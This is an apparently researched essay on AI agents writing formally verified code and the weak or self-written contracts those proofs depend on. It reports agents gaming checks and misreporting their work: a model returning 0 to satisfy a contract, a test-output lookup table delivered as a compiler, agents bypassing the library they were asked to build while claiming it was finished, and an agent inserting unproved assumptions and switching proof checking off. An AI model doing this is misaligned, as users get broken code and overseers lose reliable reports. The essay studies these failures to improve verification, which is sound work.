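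When Ma and colleagues supplied correct code and asked only for the proof, the trained model solved 76.7% of the DafnyBench tasks, compared with 93.5% when it wrote both the code and the proof. The two sets of tasks differ slightly, but the freedom to choose provable code probably helped here, as it did in Vero. Tan (2026) found in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that models learned to exploit weak contracts, so this kind of training also depends on good ones.

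### When the proof covers a model of the code

A perfect score on *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does not mean that the agent fixed every issue. The projects are in ordinary Python, and verifying a whole project would be infeasible, so the benchmark uses a small formal model for each issue. The model covers only the code that has to change, and axioms describe the unchanged functions that this code calls.

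In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The contract requires a box that contains every original point and touches the outermost point on each side. An agent can write a short program that computes this box and prove it correct for every set of points. The agent then has to make the same change in Matplotlib itself, which no verifier checks.

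Ma and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how often that step goes wrong. They asked the same 35-billion-parameter model for both a verified program and a patch.

| Held-out issues | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program fully verified | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| Patch passed the withheld tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16.5 | 15.6 |

Training improved both results by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changed. Before training, at least 16.5% of attempts produced a verified program but a patch that failed. The true share is higher if some patches passed without a finished proof.

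A stronger model makes the step from program to patch far more reliably. In September 2026, Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues. It fixed 85.0% unaided and 88.2% when told which files and functions to change. When given a correct contract, which also reveals where the change belongs, it fixed between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification language. The score fell slightly, to between 93.6% and 95.0%, when success also required a complete proof and agreement from at least two of three language-model judges that the patch matched the verified program.

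These figures show how useful a correct contract is, but not how easily a team could get one. The agent that wrote the benchmark's contracts could see the correct patch and the withheld tests, neither of which exists when a real issue arrives.

Tests can also pass patches that behave differently from the project's own fix. Ma, Mikek and colleagues had a language model search for inputs that revealed such differences in the unaided patches. Counting the patches it caught as failures lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. For patches written from a formal contract, they relied on the proof and the judges instead of this search, so the 58.2% and the 95.0% are not directly comparable.

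The gap is smaller when a program translates the code. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the Rust code into Lean automatically, apart from adjustments to a few problems. They then ran both versions on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and got the same output every time. This is still evidence from tests, but the agent could not write one program for the proof and another for delivery.

### Large projects

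Translation can also go the other way, from verified source to the code that runs. The group behind F*, a programming language for verified software, used agents this way to build a garbage collector for the OCaml language, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents wrote all of the collector's more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The resulting C code can replace the collector in OCaml 4.14.0, and the group has tested it with OCaml's compiler and runtime system.

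The group's agents also wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, again in more than 100,000 lines. It can connect to and exchange data with OpenSSL, a widely used independent implementation. The group dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available in coding agents.

Both projects are far larger than anything in the benchmarks, but they are individual successes, so they don't show how often agents succeed. The group also warns that agents can produce more than people can review, and that someone still has to check that what was proved is what was intended.

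Large projects also make it harder to fix every contract in advance. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. As of September 2026, they could change specifications as well as proofs. This can be safe for contracts between internal parts, for the same reason that an agent may write its own loop invariants. If an internal contract guarantees too little, the proof of whatever relies on it will fail. Nothing inside the project relies on the outermost contract, so an agent could weaken it without causing any proof to fail.

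## What do agents deliver when the contract asks for less than the user wants?

An agent has no reason to tamper with a contract that already accepts something easier than what the user wants. Tan's 2026 MIT thesis shows how a model learns to exploit such a contract during training. The model earned most of its score on contracts that nobody had altered.

### Returning zero

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 Dafny tasks adapted from a collection of programming problems. Each task consisted of an English description, a contract and an empty routine. The model wrote eight answers per task, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A program scored 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if it changed a clause of the contract or used a known way to bypass verification.

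On 265 held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. Since a program that compiles but fails verification earns 0.1, between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification at the peak.

Tan then read the outputs for five of the held-out tasks, the only ones that the training software had logged. The programs had become short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. In the notation used for Find, this is the model's answer to a task called Cowbell Packing:

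```
Cowbells(n, k, L) returns r
    requires the input is valid
    ensures  r ≥ 0

    r := 0
```

The model wrote only the last line. Zero is never negative, so the program meets the contract for every valid input without using the input. The stricter audit that Ma and colleagues used would not have helped, because the contract is unchanged, and their formula would give this program the same 3 points as a real solution.

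Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm:

```
Area(a, b)  =  a·b - a - b + 1

Farm(a, b) returns r
    requires a and b are valid dimensions
    ensures  r = Area(a, b)
    ensures  r ≥ 0

    r := Area(a, b)
```

The farm contract includes a helper function that computes the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts both cases as "specification hacking", but they affect users differently. The farm contract allows only one result for each pair of dimensions. If a is 5 and b is 4, every program that verifies returns 12, whether it calls the helper or does the arithmetic itself. So this contract is strong enough, and a user who trusts the formula gets the right number. The task is still bad for training, because the model gets full marks for just calling the helper, while the cowbell contract is bad for both users and training.

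Five tasks out of 265 are too few to tell how much of the rise came from faults like these. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark on how well the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed the filter based on these ratings. The collection used for the first experiment had the lowest pass rate of the large sources, with 196 of its 677 tasks passing (29%), compared with 58% of tasks from all other sources.

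After training on the filtered tasks, the same model reached a best held-out score of 0.247 and finished at 0.097. The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much gaming occurred in the first experiment, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the second experiment drew on more sources and used a different answer format. A larger model with 30 billion parameters, which could read the verifier's messages and try up to four times, later solved 32.5% of the filtered held-out tasks at its best, up from 5.4% before training.

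According to Tan, the verifier worked correctly throughout, and the choice of tasks is part of the reward. A team that trains a model on a thousand contracts teaches it to give whatever answers those contracts accept, including 0.

### Evidence from test suites

Researchers have studied weak checks on a larger scale with tests than with contracts. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test did all three in one query. The specification required such combinations to work, so a correct system would pass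 both sets of tests.

Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among systems with reference versions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000. In their fitted trend, size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

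In the most blatant case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a program that looked up its input in that table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

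Such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, a database had separate code for each feature and no way for the parts to share information. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest programmer who ran out of time could have delivered the same database. The gap between the two pass rates therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, and "reward hacking" is a misleading name for much of it.

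The lookup table would fail against a contract, because a proof has to cover programs that are not in the table. The database's fault could survive if the contract had one clause per feature, each covering only queries that use that feature alone. Such a contract permits any result for a query that combines features.

The clearest parallel is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs, and when Zhao and colleagues tried it on new combinations of features, it handled more than 97% of the valid programs. But it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. A contract whose precondition says that the input is a valid C program has the same gap, so a compiler proved correct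 against it could still accept invalid programs.

Contracts have an advantage over tests when someone tries to close a hole in the specification. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combined features, which cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the C compiler's by 25. An agent can respond to more tests with more special cases. If someone adds a clause to a contract, any program that verifies meets both the old clauses and the new one. If the agent fails to produce such a program, the user knows it failed.

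### A check on the wrong part

A check can also be accurate but apply to something other than what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A correct library would pass all 222 of their tests of the table's behaviour. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which failed, but not how they worked.

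A library runs only when an application calls it, so the tests ran on a small demo application. The agents that used the tests built this demo themselves. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz then checked whether four functions, such as sorting and column resizing, came from the library or from the demo.

| What the agent did | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo replaced part of the library |
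| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked without access to the tests | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Had access but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Ran the tests while working | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |

The agents in the first two rows wrote real but unfinished libraries, and the researchers supplied the demos for scoring. In seven of the other runs, the agent wrote at least one of the four functions directly into the demo, and the library's version was unused or missing. In one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a run with a working library, the same change made 12 of those tests fail. One agent reported a finished component library but had delivered a single 1,758-line demo file.

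Even when agents with access to the tests delivered the library, they did less of the work that the tests did not measure. All three Claude runs without the tests produced a package ready for publication and at least ten files of the agent's own unit tests. None of the six Claude runs with access to the tests produced either. The study covered 18 runs on one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

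A contract on the library's own sorting function would prevent part of this, because that function would have to meet it. A contract on the demo would have the same weakness as the tests. SWE-Proof left a similar gap between the verified program and the patch. Other parts of the request, such as making the library reusable, don't relate inputs to outputs, so preconditions and postconditions can't express them.

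### Does optimisation always end in gaming?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, generalise from results like these in *The Verification Horizon*. They argue that people can't fully state what they want, so every test, judge or other check is only a substitute for it. Training a model against the substitute teaches it to exploit the difference between the two. They call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising for long enough towards an imperfect objective, and conclude that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve.

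Their own training supports the practical advice. With tests as the reward, their model learned shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. They added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour and updated its list of patterns during training. On three sets of software issues, the average share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor was 28.6% without this training and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The monitor also did the final grading, so any shortcut it didn't detect counted as clean. A correct fix copied from the internet still fixes the user's bug, so, like the call to the farm helper, it is mainly a problem for training.

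The word "inevitable" needs more support than an experiment can give. Wang and colleagues cite Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who give a precise definition. A score is hackable if there are two behaviours p and q such that:

```
score(p) > score(q)     but     value(p) < value(q)
```

Here "value" means what the user cares about. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value more. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is still imperfect, but no plan scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. They prove that useful imperfect scores of this second kind exist for any finite set of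 behaviours.

A program scores 1 if it verifies against the contract and 0 if it doesn't. Hacking the contract therefore requires an accepted program that is worse for the user than some rejected one. The Find contract without its third clause can be hacked, because it accepts a program that always answers "not found" and rejects one that is right on every array but one. If a contract permits only the behaviour the user wants most, it can't be hacked, because no rejected behaviour is better. No amount of training can then produce an accepted program that behaves worse.

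Training adds a complication because the model produces a random mixture of programs. Skalse and colleagues show that if every mixture is possible, a score is safe only if it ranks all mixtures as the user would, or if one of the two rankings treats all mixtures as equal. Suppose a model writes the right program 40% of the time and a nearly right one 60% of the time. Training could shift this to 50% right and 50% useless, which would raise the average score but leave someone who had to use every program worse off. A user who accepts only verified programs avoids this problem, because they would have rejected the nearly right programs anyway.

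Wang and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it meets a given non-trivial requirement on its behaviour. A verifier can still avoid accepting any incorrect program if it rejects some correct ones.

When a contract is exact, then, the argument applies only to what the contract omits. Most of the verified competition programs in the previous section gave right answers but would have failed by running out of time or memory. An exact contract can also describe the wrong behaviour. If the farm formula had a sign error, every verified program would return the same wrong area.

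*Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language in which the user writes only a specification and must prove it unambiguous, and a language model in the compiler writes the code. That requirement would exclude the cowbell contract, which allows endless different answers, but not a farm contract with a wrong formula. It is also sometimes stricter than users need. A contract is good enough if it permits nothing the user would refuse, so the route planner's contract can allow any of several equally short routes.

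### The same gap under three producers

Many practical contracts will permit something the user would refuse. How much harm follows depends on what produces the code. It could be an agent that tries to please the user, one that has had long training against the check, or one that wants to deceive. Under the cowbell contract, which accepts any non-negative number, they would probably deliver different programs:

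| Producer | Likely program | Would a few tests expose a fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to please | A real packing algorithm, perhaps with a mistake | Often |
| Trained hard against the verifier | Always returns 0 | Almost at once |
| Wants to deceive | Right except on inputs it has chosen | Probably not |

An agent that tries to satisfy the user also reads the English description and does its best on whatever the contract leaves out. The user then loses only the protection that a better contract would have given. The Copilot runs without tests fit this pattern, as the agents wrote real libraries, although these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours.

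Training a model against a check pushes it towards whatever passes most easily. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In two of the coding settings, for example, one of the tests expected a wrong answer, and writing code to pass it counted as gaming the task. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed the tasks more often, a relative increase of 32% to 170%. Some of the increase came from greater ability, since before this training, the models sometimes made too little progress to cheat.

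The harm is systematic, because the model will write code that returns 0 whenever the contract allows it. The harm also grows with training, even if the contracts don't change. But a program chosen because it is easy to write usually isn't designed to look right, so a user who tries one ordinary example will probably notice the problem.

A deceptive agent would look for the most damaging behaviour the contract permits and hide it where nobody is likely to test. None of these experiments shows an agent doing this on its own initiative. The closest is a test of the contracts in SWE-Proof, in which Ma, Mikek and colleagues instructed an agent to write code that would verify while doing something the issue forbids. For example, one of the twenty programs written to attack a single contract verified, but it also passed the project's hidden tests and turned out to be a legitimate alternative solution.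 A malicious agent would keep looking and would not report what it found.

Users usually can't tell which kind of producer they have, and the same model may not always be the same kind. Claude Opus 4.7 built real libraries when it had no tests, but when it had tests, it bypassed part of the library in two of the three runs whose instructions didn't warn against treating the tests as the goal. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz could not determine whether the agents knew what they were doing. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which looks deliberate, but its final report described a complete library as if it had not noticed the difference.

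Adding a few ordinary tests to a weak contract is an easy defence against a model that always returns 0, and the tests also catch many honest mistakes. They do little against an agent that chooses which inputs to get wrong. A user who can't rule out such an agent can count on nothing better than the worst program the contract accepts.

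## What goes wrong when the agent writes the contract as well?

Users who ask an agent for code rarely have a formal contract ready, so the agent often has to write one from an English description. The verifier can then prove only that the agent's code satisfies the agent's contract, and both may be wrong in the same way.

Consider again the faulty version of Find with the loop test i < n − 1, which breaks clause 2 when x is missing. An agent that writes its own contract could get the same loop accepted in at least three ways:

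| What goes wrong | The agent's contract | Why the faulty loop verifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misreads the task | Adds `requires x occurs in a` | The loop is right whenever x is present |
| The agent fits the contract to its code | Replaces clause 2 with `i < n - 1 ⇒ a[i] = x` | The clause has the same slip as the loop test |
| The agent drops what it can't prove | Leaves out clause 2 | Clauses 1 and 3 are true of the faulty loop |

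If the agent writes the contract before the code, it can't tailor the contract to code it has already written, and freezing the contract at that point prevents the agent from weakening it later. Neither step helps if the agent misreads the task, because it will probably misread it the same way when it writes the code.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

Philipp's project, published in July 2026, is a detailed record of agents working under their own contracts. The agents (first GPT-5.5, then Claude Opus 4.8) started from published standards or English descriptions and wrote the contracts, code, tests and proof annotations. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the contracts. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, including a hash map that a person wrote. All 49,280 proof obligations passed, but what the proofs establish varies a great deal:

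| Part | What the proofs establish | Lines of code | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic library | Right results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519; otherwise mainly no run-time errors | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| Certificate authority | Right results when parsing; otherwise no run-time errors | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
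| SSH, for remote login | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Right results | 1,800 | 5,039 |

"Right results" means the code agrees with a mathematical model of what it should compute. Philipp's agents reached this level only where the mathematics was simple enough to model.

The cryptographic library includes FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and one of its routines packs the bits of a message into a table of numbers. The agent's routine always put two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove found no run-time errors, and the routine passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for the smallest size. The vectors for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

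Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so the more basic problem was that no contract specified how the number of bits depends on the size. A stronger contract might not have helped if the agent had written it. An agent that assumed every size uses two bits would probably have put that in the postcondition and proved that the code satisfied it.

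The SSH fault, mentioned earlier, was in the formula for the session keys, which encrypt the connection:

```
standard:   key = HASH(K, H, X, session_id)
agent:      key = HASH(K, X, H, session_id)
```

K is a secret both sides share, H is a fingerprint of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that distinguishes the keys. The opening exchange seemed to work because it depends on H and doesn't use the session keys, but the first encrypted packet failed in a test against OpenSSH.

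The contract lacked a postcondition requiring the key to equal the standard's hash. Testing the agent's client against its own server would not have exposed the mistake, since both would have derived the same wrong keys. OpenSSH exposed it because other people had written OpenSSH from the standard. Philipp likewise points out that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests can pass because both contain the same wrong assumption. The library's proof for the LMS signature scheme has a similar limit. It shows that a signature made with a fresh key passes the library's own check, but this could also be true if the signing and checking routines shared a misreading of the standard.

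Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test vectors. An agent would then get the key formula as part of a fixed contract, and the swapped fields would make a proof fail.

The agents also weakened the check itself. When the agent could not prove some obligations in the first version of ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to accept a condition without proof, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and added a rule to the agent's instruction file against using `pragma Assume` to cover for weak code or contracts. The agent stopped doing so, but it still had a reason to evade failing proofs, and it later marked many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof altogether.

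The hash map, a table that stores values under keys, is different because a person wrote its contract. Its proof shows that the map, including the code that manages its memory, behaves like an abstract mathematical map. The proof took 2.8 obligations per line of code, compared with 0.3 for SSH. These counts depend on both coding style and the contract, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much less the SSH proofs covered. For the hash map, a successful proof meant that the code did what a person had asked for. But a person also wrote the code, so the example is little evidence of how well an agent codes to someone else's contract.

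### Misread tasks

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 language models to turn English task descriptions into contracts. One task was to return the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as the same *letter* at least twice in a row. None of the models got this contract right in ten attempts. The contracts from Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close, but they also counted repeated digits. For the strings "book" and "a111", the right answer is "book", but a contract with this mistake requires "a111". If the same model also wrote the program, it would probably make the same mistake there, and the proof would succeed.

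Prasetya and colleagues gave models 40 tasks and had them write the contracts as Python functions without seeing any code. They counted a contract as right if its result matched that of their own contract on every test case. The best model, Claude 3.7, was right in 78% of attempts on average. The handwritten tests missed some errors. Of Claude 3.7's postconditions that passed all of those tests, 9.6% failed when the team added automatically generated tests. The newest of these models came out in the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

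*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower success rates. Six models received an English description and a correct program for each of 164 short programming problems, and wrote contracts for the proof assistant Rocq. To pass, a contract had to compile and provably accept every correct example, an average of 756 per problem. It failed if a language model could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

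| Model | Contracts that compiled | Contracts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78% in one study and 1.8% in the other, although Prasetya and colleagues had adapted their tasks from the same 164 problems. Most of this difference probably comes from the method. Four-fifths of Claude's Rocq contracts did not compile, and passing also required many proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which supplied the proofs, could complete them for only 30.5% of the contracts human experts had written, so its own score of 28.0% is close to the highest that could be expected on this test. Yang and colleagues conclude that on simple tasks the models mostly struggled to write valid Rocq and less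 often misunderstood the task.

Real software issues leave more room for misunderstanding. In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own contract for each of 500 issues, prove that its code met the contract, and then submit a patch. It fixed between 83.8% and 85.6% of the issues, depending on the verification language, compared with 85.0% without contracts. When it was given a correct contract, it fixed about 95%. The agent had little trouble with the proofs. When success also required a proof that the code met the agent's contract and a patch that matched the verified code, the score fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

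Ma and colleagues then had the model write contracts from the issues alone, and three language-model auditors tried to find faults in them. Only 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of what the issue required. A fix often involves several functions, and a contract may describe one perfectly and omit another. Faults within the functions that a contract did cover were much less common. For instance, 13.1% of the contracts would have rejected correct behaviour.

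### Contracts that follow faulty code

An agent that understands the task can still write a bad contract if it looks at the code while writing it. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026). They collected 1,403 C programs that human programmers had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were right and 903 were wrong. Three models received a problem description and a program, with no hint of whether the program was right, and wrote a contract and loop invariants. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the contract. A wrong program should fail this check, so if one of the 903 passes, its contract is bad.

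| Result for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted: the contract follows the faulty code | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Accepted: the contract is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Rejected: the contract matches the task | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Rejected: the contract is wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Rejected: the contract is hard to classify | 303 | 82 | 116 |
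| No check: the contract has invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a contract that matched the task for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The verifier accepted between 33 and 83 wrong programs per model, and in most of these cases the contract followed the faulty code. Wang and colleagues sorted the contracts automatically by running them on test cases. This sorting agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150 contracts, but the human reviewers also found more contracts that followed the code (48) than were merely too weak (27).

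A successful proof is better evidence than it appears from the table alone, but it is far from conclusive. Under GPT-5.5's contracts, the verifier accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. If half of all programs were wrong, about 13% of those accepted would be wrong. Under GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, the figure would be 39%.

The study also shows why fitting the contract to the code is tempting. For right programs, the three models' contracts verified 18.5% of the time when the models saw both the description and the code. When they saw only the code, the rate was higher, at 22.7%. One task was to count the cells in a growing diamond shape, which the description defined step by step, with each diamond adding a layer to the one before. GPT-5.5 turned this into a step-by-step contract, and Frama-C could not prove that it matched the formula in the code. When the model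 saw only the code, it copied the formula:

```
ensures  result = 2·n·(n - 1) + 1

return 2·n·(n - 1) + 1
```

The proof is immediate because the two lines are the same. It would be just as immediate if both lines had a plus sign where the minus sign belongs. The step-by-step contract is a better check because it doesn't come from the code, which is also why it was hard to prove.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having the model first work out the contract from the description alone, then revise it up to three times using the verifier's messages. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs that received a faithful contract rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first revision and then fell. A failed proof can mean that either the code or the contract is wrong, and a model that guesses wrong about which may revise a correct contract until it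 fits incorrect code.

The team switched off the models' thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, so these figures may understate what the models can do. But the contest problems should have been easier than most software tasks because they are described more precisely.

Tests have the same weakness. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), an earlier study found that tests generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

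### Contracts weakened to pass

When a proof fails, an agent can repair the code, add the missing proof steps, or weaken the contract. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, built a system in which GPT-5.4 writes C code and its contract together and revises both after failed proofs. They warn that repeated revision can weaken a contract until it no longer captures the intended behaviour. Their system therefore compares each verified contract with the original English description. Of the 298 programs that verified, it rejected 51 because the contract contradicted the description, could not be matched to it, or required nothing specific to the task.

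Wang, Sun and colleagues built a second version of the system, replacing their detailed advice on writing provable code and contracts with generic instructions. In that version, 51 of 183 verified programs (28%) had contracts that required nothing specific to the task, compared with 17 of 298 (6%) in the full system. Such a contract might require only that the program read valid memory and return a number within some range. These counts don't show whether the model wrote the contract that way at first or weakened it later. Even the contracts that passed were not always complete, because the researchers accepted any that captured at least one branch of the required behaviour.

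Training can reward a model for writing empty contracts. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write contracts and loop invariants for existing Dafny programs. An answer earns 0.05 if it contains readable code, 0.15 more if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. An empty contract can therefore earn 0.50 without rejecting any wrong outputs. The remaining 0.50 depends on how many wrong outputs the contract rejects. The team produced these outputs by running the program and having a language model change the results.

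One example is a routine called Max, which returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The example's wrong outputs are 3, 14 and 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array.

| Contract for Max | Wrong outputs rejected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The array is not empty (precondition); the result is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The result is at least as large as every element and is in the array, unless the array is empty | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
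| The same, and the result is −1 for an empty array | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| `ensures true` | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Any contract that compiles but fails to verify | not counted | 0.2 |

Under this formula, the empty contract `ensures true` would score more than twice as high as a serious attempt that fails to verify. A model that rarely succeeds with serious contracts could therefore learn to write empty ones. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving zero to empty contracts, including those with the precondition "false". They also give zero to answers that contain unproved assumptions or change the program.

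Training with this reward nearly doubled the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that verified, to 10.4% on the main test set. Its contracts rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2%, so most of the contracts were still weak. An experiment with a smaller model showed a trade-off between strength and provability. When the team removed the reward for verifying, the contracts rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs instead of 22.2%, but fewer of them verified than before this training began.

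SpecRL discourages weak contracts, but it assumes that the program is right. The faulty version of Find returns 3 when it looks for 5 in [7, 4, 9, 4], so the method would treat every other answer as wrong, including the correct answer, 4. A contract that rejected the correct answer could then earn a higher score. The method suits programs that people already trust, but it can't show whether an agent's new code does what the user wants.

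### What the agent's own contract can still do

Some of what a verifier checks does not depend on how the agent understood the task. GNATprove derives its checks for overflow, array bounds and uninitialised variables from the rules of the language. The agent's SSH code used the wrong keys, but the parts that GNATprove examined could not read past the end of a buffer. That is valuable in security software, where attackers often exploit such errors. An agent could try to avoid these checks by writing a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, but the verifier would then require every verified caller to satisfy that precondition.

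A contract written by the agent can also catch the agent's own slips. If the agent understands Find correctly but mistypes the loop test, its contract will probably have the right clause 2, and the proof will fail. In the study of wrong C programs, the models wrote a faithful contract about a quarter of the time even though they were looking at faulty code. Contracts between the internal parts of a program are safer, and according to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, people can audit them less carefully.

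A contract shows how the agent understood the task. From the line `requires x occurs in a`, a reviewer can see that the agent has not considered missing values, which is harder to see from a loop test that is off by one. In the SWE-Proof experiments, the auditors' verdict on a contract was a good guide to whether the patch worked, although they never saw the patch. The contract failed the audit in 92.3% of cases when the agent had not fixed the issue and in 50.5% when it had. The agent fixed about 85% of the issues, so roughly a quarter of the patches with a faulty contract failed, compared with about 3% of those with a sound one.

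These auditors were language models that could run the verifier and test counterexamples. People may do worse, as the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests.

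## Does a contract from a second model count as written apart?

If an agent's own contract tends to repeat the agent's mistakes, having a second model write it helps, but less than one might expect. Different models often make the same mistakes, and the second model has no more information than the first about what an unclear request left out.

### Degrees of separation

A contract can be separate from the code in five ways. It may have a different author, or an author with information the coding agent lacks. The author may write it before the code exists, or at least without seeing the code. The agent may also be unable to edit the contract. The table lists common arrangements, from most separate to least.

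| Who writes the contract | Different author | Extra information | Before the code | Without seeing the code | Agent can't edit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Another engineer, from the written request | yes | some | yes | yes | yes |
| A second company's model, from the same request | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the same request | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
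| A second model, after reading the code | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| The same model in the same session, after writing the code | no | no | no | no | no |

Each kind of separation protects against a different fault. Freezing the contract stops the agent from weakening it, and hiding the code stops the contract's author from copying the code's mistakes. A fresh session of the same model therefore ranks above a second model that has read the code, though this ranking is a judgement, not a measurement. A different author may also correctly read a request that the agent misread, which is how Philipp's test against OpenSSH exposed the mistake in the SSH keys. But if the request doesn't contain the answer, only extra information will help.

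### What shared mistakes cost

A wrong program passes the verifier only if the contract is also wrong in a way that accepts that program. Suppose an agent writes programs for 1,000 tasks, and 100 of the programs and 100 of the contracts are wrong. These rates and the ones below are invented for illustration.

If the errors are independent, a tenth of the wrong programs will have a wrong contract. Suppose one in five of those contracts happens to accept the program. If both models instead tend to fail on the same tasks, half of the wrong programs might have a wrong contract, and three in five of those contracts might accept the program because both models made the same mistake.

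| Out of 1,000 tasks | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong programs | 100 | 100 |
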